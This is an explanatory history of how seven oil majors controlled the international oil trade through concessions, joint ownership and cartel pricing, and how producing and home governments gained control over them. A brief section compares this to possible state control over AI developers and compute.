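# Oil companies, resource nationalism and the struggle between states and firms over strategic commodities

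## The companies, the states and what they fought over

From the 1920s to the 1970s, seven oil companies, nearly all of them privately owned, dominated the international oil trade. They pumped most of the crude oil that crossed borders, shipped it in their own tankers, refined it and sold the gasoline. The governments of the producing countries received a payment but had little say over anything else. Between 1950 and 1980, those governments took the larger share of the income, then control over price and output, and finally ownership of the wells.

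*An industry restructured* (2010) puts the oil capacity that changed hands at just under half the world total. That capacity supplied about 80 percent of world crude exports, while the United States, Canada and the communist countries used most of their own oil at home.

### Why oil was worth fighting over

Oil became a military commodity in the decade before the First World War, when the great navies, led by the British and American, began to switch from coal to oil. The war brought in submarines, airplanes, tanks and trucks, which all ran on oil. In 1917 and 1918, shortages threatened to immobilize the Royal Navy and the French army, and both governments sent urgent requests to Washington. By the last year of the war, according to American Foreign Relations' *Oil and world power*, the United States was supplying more than 80 percent of the oil the Allies needed.

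Japan was in a worse position before the next war, since it depended on the United States for 80 percent of its oil at the end of the 1930s. In 1941 the United States, Britain and the Netherlands imposed an embargo because Japan had moved to take all of Indochina. The Japanese government responded by choosing to seize the oil of the Netherlands East Indies, even though that meant war with Britain and the United States.

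Dependence on oil widened after the Second World War. Before 1939 oil supplied less than a tenth of the energy used in western Europe and Japan. American Foreign Relations reports that by 1973 it supplied 64 percent in western Europe and 80 percent in Japan. An interruption in supply that would once have grounded aircraft could now stop factories and leave homes cold, so no importing government could treat oil as a matter only between a company and its customers.

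Exporting governments also cared about the money. Oil from a good field sells for far more than it costs to produce. Economists call the surplus *rent*, meaning the income left after paying the costs of keeping a resource in production and a normal profit for investors. For example, according to the *Annual Report 2025* of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, it spent an average of $3.51 in 2025 to lift a barrel of oil equivalent (a unit that counts gas together with oil) and another $8.00 on capital investment in its fields. It sold its crude for an average of $69.20 a barrel, nearly $58 more than those two costs combined.

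That subtraction is rough, because the costs are averages over oil and gas while the price is for crude alone, and a private investor would also want a return on money spent in earlier years. Still, most of the $58 is rent by any reasonable accounting. The gap between price and cost changes almost entirely with the price. Argus Media reported that Aramco's average price rose to $108.10 in the second quarter of 2026, when conflict prevented free exports from inside the Gulf. At the previous year's costs, the gap would have been more than $96 for each barrel sold.

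Competition does not push the price down toward $12, partly because the world also needs oil from much more expensive fields, whose costs the price has to cover, and partly because somebody has usually been holding output back. In the United States, from the Great Depression until the early 1970s, the Texas Railroad Commission, a state regulator, was at the center of a system that capped production so that high-cost wells could survive. Owners of cheap oil elsewhere benefited from any restraint that held up the price.

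Rent matters so much in this history because a government can take more of it without driving the producer away. The producer may object, but it has enough reason to carry on unless the tax also cuts into its ordinary profit. Company and government can therefore argue for decades over how to divide the rent while the oil keeps flowing.

### The seven companies and their contracts

Three of the seven companies came out of Standard Oil, the monopoly that the US Supreme Court broke up in 1911. Two more, Texaco and Gulf, grew from the Spindletop field in Texas, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Seven Sisters redux*. Royal Dutch/Shell was a merger of a Dutch producer in the Far East and a British oil shipper and trader. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company supplied the British navy, and the British government owned 51 percent of it for a time. Enrico Mattei, who ran Italy's state oil company and resented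 being excluded from the group, popularized the nickname "Seven Sisters" for the companies, which the industry itself called *majors*.

| Company | Home state | Later name | Successor today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil of New Jersey | United States | Exxon | ExxonMobil |
| Standard Oil of New York | United States | Mobil | ExxonMobil |
| Standard Oil of California (Socal) | United States | Chevron | Chevron |
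| Texas Company | United States | Texaco | Chevron |
| Gulf Oil | United States | Gulf | Chevron |
| Anglo-Persian Oil Company | Britain | Anglo-Iranian, then British Petroleum | BP |
| Royal Dutch/Shell | Netherlands and Britain | Shell | Shell |

Some lists add an eighth, the Compagnie Française des Pétroles, now TotalEnergies.

A company's *home state* is the country where it is based, whose government may protect it, regulate it or own part of it. The *host state* is the country where its wells are. For the majors, these were almost always different countries and often very unequal. Britain and the United States were great powers, while several of the early host states were poor monarchies or territories under foreign rule.

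Companies worked under a contract called a *concession*, in which the host state gave them the exclusive right to find, produce and sell a territory's oil for a long period in return for payments. Socal obtained its Saudi concession in 1933, and it was to last sixty years. After the first exports in 1939, King Ibn Saud enlarged the area to 444,000 square miles. *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, a US Senate subcommittee's history, compares this to Texas, Louisiana, Oklahoma and New Mexico combined. Concessions have outlasted the companies' dominance. Aramco now works under one from the Saudi government, with an initial term of forty years, but the government also owns more than 80 percent of the company.

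*Resource nationalism* is a host state's effort to gain more income from the resources on its territory, or more control over them. It can be as mild as a higher tax. *Crude Knowledge* describes how, in the middle of the twentieth century, newly independent states added sovereign rights over natural resources to their claims to govern themselves. According to the same work, American companies owned 63.9 percent of the world's oil in 1957, and British Petroleum and Shell owned another 14.5 percent.

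The strongest form of resource nationalism is *nationalization*, the transfer of a company's assets or rights to the state, with or without compensation. Mexico nationalized its oil in 1938. Iran did so in 1951, but after a 1953 coup backed by the British and American intelligence services, it lost most of what it had gained. Other states reached a similar end through *participation*, buying a share of the concession and raising it in steps. Under a 1972 plan, several Gulf states were to start with 25 percent and reach 51 percent ten years later, but they moved much faster. The shares usually went to a state-owned *national oil company*.

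### Five powers that "control" can mean

Controlling an oil industry can mean taking the income, setting the price, setting the output, choosing the buyers, or owning and operating the assets. Different parties can hold these powers at the same time, so the transfer of control is hard to date to a single event, such as the price rises of 1973. The Texas Railroad Commission, for example, limited the output of wells it did not own. The Saudi government sets the country's maximum production, and Aramco warns investors that the government may change that maximum at its sole discretion.

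The division of income was the first thing to change. Until 1950, companies in the Middle East usually paid the host state a fixed royalty on each ton and kept the rest. Host states then began to tax profits, starting at about half. As the tax rate rose, so did the *government take*, the share of income that the host state received through royalties, taxes and profit shares. *Countershock* explains that the tax companies owed in the Persian Gulf came to be calculated from the *posted price*, the price they published for their crude, whatever the oil actually sold for. A company that cut its posted price therefore also cut the host government's revenue.

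The power to set that price passed to the exporters in October 1973. They acted through the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which five of them had founded in 1960. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Oil Markets and Prices* describes OPEC as inheriting the majors' system of administered prices, except that independent buyers and sellers now actually traded oil at the official price. Growing supplies from producers outside OPEC undercut that price, and the system collapsed in 1985. The companies did not regain the power to set prices. Market trading has set the price since then, though exporters still influence it through how much they produce.

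For most of the concession era, companies decided how much oil to produce. A major with fields in several countries could pump more in one and less in another, and a host government that wanted more revenue could only ask the company to raise output. During the 1970s governments began to set formal production limits of their own, and in 1982 OPEC's members agreed on joint quotas.

Producing states took longer to gain control over who bought their oil, because the majors owned the channels through which it reached consumers. Much of the majors' crude went straight to their own refineries and never came up for sale. According to *The Changing Structure Of The International Oil Market* (1982), a study by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the majors marketed 75 percent of all internationally traded crude before the 1973 embargo, 50 percent in 1978 and 42 percent in 1981. Direct sales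 by producing countries rose from 2.4 million barrels a day in 1973 to almost 13 million around the end of the decade (the study gives both 1979 and 1981 as the date for that figure). Some sellers also specified in their contracts where the oil could go. By the end of 1980, between 3 and 6 million barrels a day of OPEC oil was sold under severe restrictions that normally barred the buyer from reselling it.

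States could deny oil to a buyer before they sold much of it themselves. When Arab governments declared an embargo on the United States in October 1973, foreign companies still owned most of the oil in the ground and handled most of the sales. A government did not need to own the companies to deny oil to a buyer, because it could give them orders on its own territory.

Exporting governments took ownership of most of OPEC's oil during the 1970s, mostly after 1973. They owned 2 percent in 1970, 20 percent in 1973 and 80 to 90 percent by the end of 1980, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by GAO. MERIP's *OPEC's Decade* (1984) puts the majors' ownership share of world production at 61 percent in 1970 and 22 percent in 1981. Governments could acquire an oil field quickly but needed years to train people to run it. *An industry restructured* places most of the transfer of operating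 and selling responsibility after the transfer of ownership, in the second half of the decade of OPEC's dominance.

| Power | Who held it in the early concession era | When it passed to the exporting states |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the income | Companies, after a fixed royalty | About half from 1950; more than half from 1970; most of it after 1973 |
| Setting the price | Companies, through posted prices | October 1973; lost to the market from 1985 |
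| Setting the output | Companies | During the 1970s, country by country; joint OPEC quotas from 1982 |
| Choosing the buyers | Companies, mainly through their own refineries | Embargo in 1973; direct sale of most OPEC crude by about 1980 |
| Owning and operating the assets | Companies | Ownership mostly between 1973 and 1980; operation mostly in the late 1970s |

All five rows concern crude oil in the exporting countries. Much less changed further along the supply chain. GAO found that Western companies still controlled refining, distribution and marketing, and that the majors' share of oil product sales, about 40 percent, had declined only marginally.

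### The same question about artificial intelligence

A *state takeover* is the transfer of control over an industry from firms to a state, as when a minister seizes an oil company's wells. Political scientists and economists usually use the term "state capture" for something close to the opposite, in which private firms bend laws and officials to their own ends, as when an oil company bribes a minister to write its tax law. A takeover can be partial, as it was in oil for most of the period between 1950 and 1980.

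Artificial intelligence (AI) is now a candidate strategic commodity. An *AI developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models and offers them to users. It needs *compute*, the chips and data centers that train and run the models. Training produces *model weights*, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. For the most part, the developers and the firms that supply their compute hold powers like those the major oil companies once held. They collect the income, set the price of access, decide how much capacity to build, choose their customers, and own and operate the assets.

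Could these powers pass to states, as the powers over oil did? Host states gained the powers over oil, while home states mostly tried to defend their companies. A data center also has a host state, and the developer that uses it has a home state, which may be a different country. The question therefore has to be asked separately for each power and for each government that might want it.

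## How seven companies controlled the international oil trade

The majors' control began with contracts that kept everyone else away from the oil. Joint ownership of fields then let them hold back production, and they also owned most of the tankers, refineries and filling stations that a rival would have needed.

### What a concession granted

In May 1901 the Shah of Persia (now Iran) granted William Knox D'Arcy, a rich investor living in London, the sole right to find, produce and sell oil for sixty years. The contract covered about 1,242,000 square kilometers, the whole country except five northern provinces, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's Evolving Role*. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, the future BP, later took over the contract.

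The contract, which Milestone Documents' *D'Arcy Concession* (1901) reproduces in full, gave D'Arcy much more than the right to drill. Only he could lay pipelines to the Persian Gulf, and the government promised not to let anyone else build one from the excluded provinces to the south coast, so a rival who found oil in the north could not have piped it to the Gulf. D'Arcy could use uncultivated state land free of charge, and he paid no taxes or customs duties. In return, the government was to receive £20,000 in cash, £20,000 in shares and 16 percent of annual net profits. After sixty years, the buildings and equipment would become state property without compensation.

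D'Arcy had to send experts to explore and had to form a company within two years, but none of the contract's eighteen articles required him to produce a set amount of oil. The government could appoint a commissioner to look after its interests, but the commissioner needed D'Arcy's agreement to set up any supervision. The company alone therefore decided how much to pump, even though Persia's income depended on its profits.

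The two sides soon quarreled over money. At one point the company withheld royalties because it blamed Persia for £614,000 of damage to its pipeline. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company*, a British Treasury official who investigated on Persia's behalf faulted the company for not paying its full dues. Persia canceled the concession in December 1932, and the parties signed a new one in April 1933.

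The new agreement reduced the concession area by about four fifths. According to the text in the Qatar Digital Library's *Coll 28/85 'Persia. Relations with H.M.G. Anglo-Persian Oil Company'*, the company could keep no more than 100,000 square miles after 1938, but it could choose which ones. It also gained 32 years, since D'Arcy's concession would have ended in 1961 and the new one ran until 1993.

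Persia gained a steadier income. A second file, the Qatar Digital Library's *Coll 28/55 'Persia. Anglo-Persian Oil Company. Relations with Persian Govt.'*, contains the payment terms. The company owed four shillings for each ton it exported or sold in Persia, plus 20 percent of what it distributed to its ordinary shareholders above £671,250, with a combined minimum of £750,000 a year. The per-ton royalty alone reached that minimum at 3.75 million tons. Above the minimum, Persia's revenue still depended on how much oil the company wanted to sell.

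A company that had a whole territory to itself could also leave oil in the ground and wait for a better price. In Texas, many landowners could drill into the same field, so each had a reason to pump before the neighbors did.

### Joint ownership and the Red Line

Waiting made sense for each major only if the others waited too. The majors could watch and restrain one another because they jointly owned several of the main producing companies. The table shows each owner's percentage at the end of the 1940s, using later company names.

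| Owner | Iraq Petroleum Company | Aramco (Saudi Arabia) | Kuwait Oil Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 23.75 | – | 50 |
| Shell | 23.75 | – | – |
| Exxon | 11.875 | 30 | – |
| Mobil | 11.875 | 10 | – |
| Socal | – | 30 | – |
| Texaco | – | 30 | – |
| Gulf | – | – | 50 |
| Compagnie Française des Pétroles | 23.75 | – | – |
| Calouste Gulbenkian | 5 | – | – |

The Iraq Petroleum Company grew out of a venture that Gulbenkian, an Armenian dealmaker, had put together before the First World War. It produced crude for its owners and did not compete with them for customers. The owners had to approve new wells and pipelines jointly, so each learned what the others were planning. BP, Shell and Exxon had plenty of oil elsewhere and preferred to keep Iraq's in reserve, while the French company had little and pressed for faster development. For years, the company produced only from fields that covered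 half of one percent of Iraq's area.

*Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East* quotes a 1946 memorandum by Ronald Stoner, a director of Socal. He argued that Exxon could not get ahead of Shell by producing more oil, because it shared its foreign fields with Shell and every increase in its own supply gave Shell more as well.

In the Red Line Agreement of 1928, the owners of the Iraqi company had also promised not to compete for new fields. The American companies had entered the venture after their government demanded an "open door" for all nations in Middle Eastern oil, but Gulbenkian later wrote of the agreement, "Never was the open door so hermetically sealed." None of the owners could seek a concession independently of the others inside the former Ottoman Empire, though Kuwait lay outside the line.

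The agreement restrained only its members. Socal, which had not signed it, acquired oil rights in Bahrain and Saudi Arabia during the 1930s. By 1946 Exxon was getting only 9,300 barrels a day from Iraq, its sole source in the Middle East, while its Venezuelan subsidiary produced 450,000.

Socal and its partner Texaco sold their Saudi oil through a joint venture called Caltex. Since a barrel cost 33 cents to produce, Caltex could sell it for as little as 90 cents, while the older majors charged $1.30 or more. By 1947 Caltex had tripled its market share. Exxon and Mobil decided to buy into Aramco, partly to get oil and partly to stop this competition.

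Their plan depended on the price at which Aramco sold oil to its own shareholders. Until then it had supplied them at cost. Exxon wanted it to charge something close to the market price and divide the profit among all the owners. If Aramco charged $1.20 a barrel and Caltex resold the oil for 90 cents, Caltex would lose 30 cents a barrel while Aramco earned 87 cents. Socal and Texaco would own 60 percent of Aramco after the merger, so about 52 of those 87 cents would come back to them. Their combined gain would be 22 cents a barrel, instead of the 57 cents they would have made if Aramco sold at cost. The other 35 cents would go to Exxon and Mobil, whose customers Caltex was trying to win.

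Exxon and Mobil did not explain this part of the plan before the merger, and Socal wrongly assumed that it could keep selling at 90 cents. Stoner had opposed the deal because he wanted Socal and Texaco to stay in Saudi Arabia without new partners and sell crude to smaller American companies, which were looking for foreign oil. The Senate history concludes that this would have radically changed the industry by giving those companies a large say in how much the Middle East produced.

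The four American companies signed the merger contracts in March 1947, but Exxon and Mobil still had to get out of the Red Line Agreement. Their English lawyers argued that it had lapsed during the war because the French company and Gulbenkian had been in German-occupied France and had legally become "enemies." The French company sued, and the partners settled in 1948 on terms that gave it more Iraqi oil.

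### Market shares and Gulf-plus prices

The majors also made agreements about selling. In 1928 the heads of Exxon, Shell and BP met at Achnacarry Castle in Scotland and agreed to stop fighting over markets. Their pact was called the *As-Is agreement* because each company was to keep the market share it already had. The members were to share facilities and avoid building duplicates. They would also exchange oil, so that a company with a customer far from its own wells could supply that customer from a partner's nearby field.

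A company that undercut the others would have upset their market shares, so the sellers also needed a common price. They used a formula called *Gulf-plus*. Wherever the oil came from, the buyer paid the price at American ports on the Gulf of Mexico plus the cost of shipping oil from there. In *The Grand Jury Investigation of the International Oil Cartel*, a January 1953 paper for the National Security Council, the US Department of Justice called this basis for pricing Middle Eastern oil a fiction.

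The following example uses invented round numbers. The price at the Texas coast is $1.00 a barrel, and all the oil in the example comes from the Persian Gulf.

| Where the buyer is | Freight charged, as if from Texas | Price the buyer pays | Actual freight from the Persian Gulf | What the seller has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abadan, on the Persian Gulf | $0.95 | $1.95 | $0.00 | $1.95 |
| Bombay | $0.90 | $1.90 | $0.20 | $1.70 |
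| Naples | $0.60 | $1.60 | $0.45 | $1.15 |
| New York | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.80 | $0.40 |

The buyer in Bombay pays 90 cents for freight that costs the seller 20. The difference, here 70 cents, is known as *phantom freight*. Anyone refueling a ship at Abadan pays for an ocean voyage that never took place. After the war, a Senate committee asked the attorney general to investigate allegations that a cartel had overcharged the US Navy for fuel it bought in the Middle East.

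Gulf-plus let every seller work out the same price for a given port without consulting the others. It also protected high-cost American wells, because Middle Eastern oil never reached a customer for less than Texas oil. In the mid-1940s the companies began using the Persian Gulf as a second starting point for freight charges. That reduced the phantom freight for nearby buyers, but the base price at the Persian Gulf still followed the American one.

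### From the well to the filling station

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, studied the industry from 1949 to 1951. President Truman at first asked the agency not to publish their report, and a Senate committee released a censored version in August 1952 as *The International Petroleum Cartel*. According to the agency's later account, the staff found that the seven companies worked through layers of jointly owned subsidiaries and controlled most of the oil, refineries, transport and marketing facilities outside the United States.

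Bamberg writes in *British Petroleum and Global Oil 1950–1975* that the seven companies had nearly 90 percent of crude production and over 70 percent of refining and marketing capacity by mid-century. The production figure almost certainly excludes the United States, which pumped about half of the world's oil, much of it from other companies' wells. The Justice Department went further, claiming that the seven controlled all the major producing areas and all the refining outside the United States.

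The terms of the Aramco merger show how much the later stages of the chain were worth. Socal and Texaco probably held the cheapest large supply of oil in the world, but Socal's analysts expected to sell only 9.2 billion barrels of it over the remaining life of the concession. With Exxon's customers, they expected to sell 18.8 billion, which would double Aramco's value from $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion. Texaco had wanted $650 million for a third of the company, but Exxon and Mobil obtained 40 percent by guaranteeing a $102 million loan.

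A host state that seized its wells would have struggled to sell the oil. It could keep the wells, and perhaps a refinery if the company had built one there, but the majors owned or chartered the tankers. They also owned most refineries abroad and the filling stations those refineries supplied. The majors were unlikely to buy the seized oil because they held concessions in other countries and did not want to encourage those governments to seize them.

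The majors also did not need that oil. An American government mission to the Middle East reported in early 1944 that the companies in Saudi Arabia, Iran, Kuwait and Iraq had far more oil than they could sell. It expected that the region could produce up to four times what the market would take for the next ten to fifteen years. Any one of the four groups of companies could by itself meet the world's entire demand for Middle Eastern oil. The majors could therefore replace one country's output with another's, as they did when Iran nationalized its oil in 1951.

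### How well the agreements worked

The Justice Department told the National Security Council that the 1928 cartel had continued without interruption and that other American companies had joined it. It cited identical bids for military fuel contracts as evidence. It also accused at least three companies of overcharging the Mutual Security Agency, which ran American foreign aid, by about $70 million in three years. It based that figure on the difference between what the agency paid and the lower prices the companies charged each other. A cartel would be expected to produce such a gap, but the gap doesn't prove that the companies were still following the 1928 pact. The department admitted that it knew only the outline of the arrangement, and it wanted a grand jury to find the rest.

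Some readers of the FTC staff's report were unimpressed. The Spectator's *Oil Accused* found no very sinister plot in it, and little news. *World Oil* (1953), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, said the seven companies' predominance outside the United States and the Soviet bloc was well known, and noted that nobody disputed that they jointly owned some fields.

Caltex is the best evidence that market sharing had limits. It tripled its market share, which it could not have done if every company's share had been fixed. The As-Is agreement may have restrained Exxon, Shell and BP, but it did not stop Caltex, a newcomer with cheaper oil, and Exxon and Mobil had to bring Caltex into a partnership.

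The companies themselves provided stronger evidence that joint ownership restrained output. In October 1946 Mobil's general counsel, George Holton, warned his colleagues that the Aramco merger would give seven companies practical control of the Eastern Hemisphere's oil reserves. He doubted that governments would leave so few companies unregulated for long.

Jack Blum, a US Senate investigator, later spent about five months reading the State Department's oil files. In the Tax Justice Network's podcast *The Corruption Diaries*, he recalled finding agreements under which the companies voted on how much oil to produce in Saudi Arabia and, once Iranian oil returned to the market, in Iran. A company that took more than its allotment had to give the others the profit. Blum was speaking decades afterwards, but such a penalty would explain how partners with different needs kept to a common limit.

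The government reduced its criminal investigation to a civil suit, which ended in 1968 without a trial, so no court settled the matter. By then, according to Kaufman, a historian of the case, the suit's target had changed from the joint producing companies to agreements on marketing and prices.

### The newcomers

In the 1950s and 1960s the majors faced more rivals that, like the early Caltex, had oil to sell and no reason to protect the existing price. Many were American *independents*, oil companies outside the group of seven. Few had customers abroad, and those that looked for foreign oil usually planned to sell it in the United States. In the late 1950s the Eisenhower administration restricted oil imports to protect domestic producers, first by voluntary limits and then by mandatory quotas. Independents with foreign oil then had to find buyers in Europe and Asia, and the easiest way to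 win them was to charge less than the majors.

Italy's state oil company, ENI, had refineries and filling stations but not enough crude. Its head, Enrico Mattei, could offer producing countries better terms than the majors did because ENI had no older concessions in countries that would demand the same. In 1957 he made Iran's national oil company a partner in production. He also bought crude from the Soviet Union, which wanted foreign currency and equipment and was selling oil in western Europe for less than the majors charged. Because the Soviet government owned its wells, the majors had no partnership or contract through which to restrain it.

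Libya became another source of competition in the 1960s. It had divided its territory among many companies, including several independents, and its oil had only to cross the Mediterranean to reach European refineries. According to the economist Edith Penrose, whom Sampson quotes, the independents caused the normal functions of prices, "long rusty with disuse," to begin working again.

The majors kept their dominance in volume but lost some of their hold over prices. Sampson's *The Seven Sisters* cites Penrose's figures for production outside North America and the communist countries, where the seven companies' share rose from 72 percent in 1960 to 76 percent in 1966. Host governments also gained independent companies to deal with, which were easier to pressure. A major could respond to a government's demands by pumping more in another country, but an independent such as Occidental, which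 relied on Libya for its foreign oil, did not have that option.

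## How home governments bought into and supported their own oil companies

Governments of oil-importing countries also wanted control over the companies, because they depended on a few firms for a military fuel. Several of those firms were based in the importing countries, where governments could regulate and fund them. Britain and France each bought shares in an oil company. The United States tried to do the same in 1943 and failed, although American diplomats had by then spent more than twenty years helping companies obtain oil abroad.

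### Britain and Anglo-Persian, 1914

On June 17, 1914, Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, asked Parliament for £2.2 million to buy a stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP. The navy had built or adapted nearly 250 warships to burn oil, some of them alongside coal. Those designed for oil alone could not switch to coal, so the navy had to buy oil at whatever price it could get.

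Hansard's *House of Commons* (1914) records Churchill's concern about the peacetime price of oil, which had more than doubled in a few years. He did not expect to run out of oil in a war, because he argued that a government at war would pay any price and that the fleet could protect the tankers. He blamed the price rise on "a long steady squeeze by the oil trusts," chiefly Standard Oil and Shell, though he admitted that growing demand explained part of it. One member objected that at least half a dozen companies in Trinidad were independent of Shell and would welcome the government's help.

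The Admiralty had at first planned only a twenty-year contract to buy fuel. But the contract would make Anglo-Persian far more valuable, and Churchill asked why the state should not own part of the value it was creating. He also feared that Shell or a foreign company would absorb Anglo-Persian, leaving the navy with one fewer independent supplier.

Anglo-Persian needed the government's money because investors were wary of Persian ventures. Its parent, Burmah Oil, had already advanced almost £145,000 to pay dividends on its preference shares. The Spectator (1914) listed the government's purchase as £2,000,000 of ordinary shares, £1,000 of preference shares and £199,000 of debentures (loans to the company). Because the ordinary shares were new, the £2 million paid for a pipeline, storage and other plant rather than going to existing owners.

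The Treasury could appoint two directors, one of them to represent the Admiralty, and they could veto decisions by the board or a subsidiary. The other directors could appeal only to the Treasury and the Admiralty. In return, according to an official memorandum in the Qatar Digital Library's *File 3877/1912 Pt 1 'Turkey in Asia'*, the government promised to use the veto only on general policy, such as foreign and military questions, a sale of the company, or matters affecting the navy's contracts. A Treasury letter of May 1914, known as the Bradbury letter, added that the government would stay out of day-to-day commercial business. Kuiken (2014) reports in *Caught in Transition* that the government never used the veto.

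The fuel contract was secret. Churchill disclosed only that it covered less than half of the navy's needs and that the price would vary with the company's profits. He argued that the Treasury, as a shareholder, would recover whatever the Admiralty overpaid, but it could recover only part, because private shareholders and the Persian government also took a share of the profits. A more important saving was supposed to come from other suppliers, who would have to bargain with a customer that now had its own oil.

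### France and the Compagnie française des pétroles

The fuel shortage of late 1917 showed France how much it depended on foreign companies. American oil companies had stopped shipping because they decided that German submarines made the Atlantic too dangerous. On December 15, Prime Minister Georges Clemenceau warned President Woodrow Wilson by telegram that a lack of gasoline would suddenly paralyze the French armies. Wilson persuaded the companies to resume shipping, and three ships carrying 30,000 tons of gasoline reached France on December 30, according to the French historian Nouschi.

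After the war, the head of Standard Oil threatened to stop supplying France unless it gave up its wartime controls on fuel. The French government turned to Shell, whose head, Henri Deterding, promised to supply the entire country if necessary. In April 1920, Britain agreed to give France the German quarter share in what became the Iraq Petroleum Company. France at first entrusted its share of the oil to a firm in which Shell owned 51 percent, so it still relied on a foreign company.

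Prime Minister Raymond Poincaré wanted a French company instead. In a September 1923 letter to the industrialist Ernest Mercier, quoted in *Le transport maritime d'hydrocarbures*, he called the company a tool for carrying out a national oil policy. The Compagnie française des pétroles (CFP) was founded the next year without state money. Conlin (2018), in *From the Jaws of Defeat*, explains that the French banks and refiners had ties to foreign majors, so the founders spread the shares widely to keep any one major from taking control. French subsidiaries of Standard Oil, Shell and Anglo-Persian still bought some of the shares.

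The French state became a shareholder in CFP because Mercier, the company's chairman, asked it to. He wanted to build refineries, but some CFP shareholders objected because they sold fuel for foreign refiners. According to the company history *Total Compagnie Française des Pétroles S.A*, Mercier and Poincaré agreed in 1929 that the state would take 25 percent of CFP and 10 percent of a new refining subsidiary. Socialists in parliament demanded more state involvement, while the right thought the plan already went too far. In 1931 parliament raised the state's stake in CFP to 35 percent, with 40 percent of the votes and two government commissioners on the board. Mercier got his refineries, which supplied nearly a fifth of French demand by 1936.

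CFP also needed diplomatic support. Its British partners wanted to send Iraqi oil through a single pipeline to Haifa, in British-controlled Palestine. CFP prepared to sue them, and the French foreign ministry pressed the British government. The partners eventually built two pipelines, and in 1934 the French one began carrying oil to Tripoli in Lebanon, then under French rule.

### How American companies got into Iraq

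The US government had feared an oil shortage since the end of the First World War. In 1920 a senator proposed a government corporation to develop oil abroad, but Congress chose retaliation instead. Under the Mineral Leasing Act, the government could deny leases on public land to companies whose home countries shut Americans out. The government refused Shell a permit to explore in Utah, and in 1927 the Dutch government agreed to let American companies explore in the Netherlands East Indies.

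In Iraq, the State Department objected to the deal between Britain and France. It called for an "open door" because asking for special treatment for Americans would have looked like taking unfair advantage of victory in the war. *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East* notes that the department knew only American companies could use an open door at the time.

When Exxon asked the State Department for help in 1919, the department refused to back a single company but offered to support a group. Exxon and five other companies came forward. In 1928 Anglo-Persian gave up half of its stake to the American group. The State Department approved the Red Line Agreement that came with the deal, even though it had called for an open door.

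### The Petroleum Reserves Corporation, 1943

In the winter of 1942–43, shortages of aviation fuel reduced the number of fighters and bombers the United States could send into combat. American wells were also using up known reserves faster than explorers found new ones. In May 1943 Navy Secretary Frank Knox wrote that the country could "no longer safely leave its foreign oil security" to private enterprise alone. *Public Interest, Private Profits* (Petrini 2014) quotes his letter as an example of how far some members of the Roosevelt administration were willing to go.

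Saudi Arabia was the obvious place to start. Socal and Texaco owned the concession there through the company later called Aramco, and they had already asked the US government for help. The war had cut King Ibn Saud's income from oil and pilgrims, and in January 1941 he demanded another $6 million from the company. President Roosevelt refused to lend the money directly and arranged for Britain to support the king out of its loan from the United States. Britain advanced about $34 million over three years, and the companies began to fear that Britain would use its influence to take the concession.

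Early in 1943 Texaco's chairman proposed that the United States pay the Saudi king directly. In return, the companies would set aside an oil reserve from which the government could buy at preferential prices. On February 18, Roosevelt declared the defense of Saudi Arabia vital to that of the United States, which made direct aid possible.

Interior Secretary Harold Ickes wanted the government to own the concession. At the end of June, Roosevelt created the Petroleum Reserves Corporation to acquire foreign oil, and Ickes asked Socal and Texaco to sell it the whole company that held the concession. Herbert Feis, a State Department adviser who took part in the talks, later said that the two firms "had gone fishing for a cod and had caught a whale." They refused. According to *Memorandum by the Adviser on Political Relations (Murray)*, the corporation next asked for a majority and finally for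 one third, which would have left Socal and Texaco a third each. They refused that too, and the corporation's board ended the talks on November 3.

The US government had little left to bargain with, because it had granted the aid before it asked for shares. Unlike Anglo-Persian, which had needed capital in 1914, Socal and Texaco most needed somebody to pay the Saudi king, and Roosevelt had already agreed to do so. The companies also feared that selling to the state would put them "at war" with the rest of the industry.

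When the press learned of the talks, other oil companies accused the administration of using the war as an excuse to nationalize the business. They wanted diplomatic support and protection from antitrust law, but not government ownership. The State Department agreed that oil owned by American companies was just as available in an emergency as oil owned by the government. Murray, one of its advisers, worried that a purchase would interfere with negotiations with Britain over Middle Eastern oil. He recommended stopping all talks about buying into American companies, including the talks with Gulf about its half of the Kuwait concession. When the State Department asked Ickes to suspend negotiations, he reported that Ibn Saud would welcome the US government as a part owner.

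Ickes then proposed a government pipeline from the Persian Gulf to the Mediterranean. The Independent Petroleum Association of America called this a "fascist approach," and Roosevelt shelved the plan in the spring of 1944. Saudi Arabia still received $99 million in direct and indirect American aid during the war, and Socal and Texaco kept the whole concession. The US government continued to help American oil companies without owning them, notably through a tax credit for their payments to host governments.

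### Who directed whom

Historians disagree about what led to the 1914 purchase. In *Petroleum Politics and Persuasion*, Henry (2021) contrasts Frankopan, who attributes it to great-power rivalry, with Black, who sees a plot to control Middle Eastern oil. She also asks whether the company's executives talked the government into it. Churchill's account is consistent with that possibility, since the company gained a large customer as well as fresh capital.

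Conlin thinks many Americans in the 1940s were wrong to assume that Anglo-Iranian, as the company was by then called, took orders from London. The Foreign Office's conduct in Saudi Arabia supports him. In 1939 it blocked attempts by the Admiralty and the Air Ministry to secure Saudi oil. It even urged Ibn Saud to enlarge the American concession, because it feared the Americans would otherwise leave. A government that used Anglo-Iranian as its instrument would probably have pressed British claims instead.

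BP did not always follow the British government. *Multinational petroleum corporations and governments* (Miller, 1983) describes how the company systematically broke United Nations sanctions against Rhodesia that the government had called for.

The most direct test came in October 1973, when Arab producers were cutting output. On October 21, according to Sampson, Prime Minister Edward Heath summoned Eric Drake of BP and Frank McFadzean of Shell to his country house and demanded that they put British customers first. Both refused because they had contracts to honor around the world, as Engelsberg Ideas' *Britain's energy transition in the shadow of the 1970s* recounts. The government still owned about 48 percent of BP, but its veto was meant to block decisions, and it had promised not to interfere in commercial ones. Britain had bought its BP shares to fuel its navy, yet the seven majors refused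 to sell oil directly to the British and American fleets during the embargo, according to Miller.

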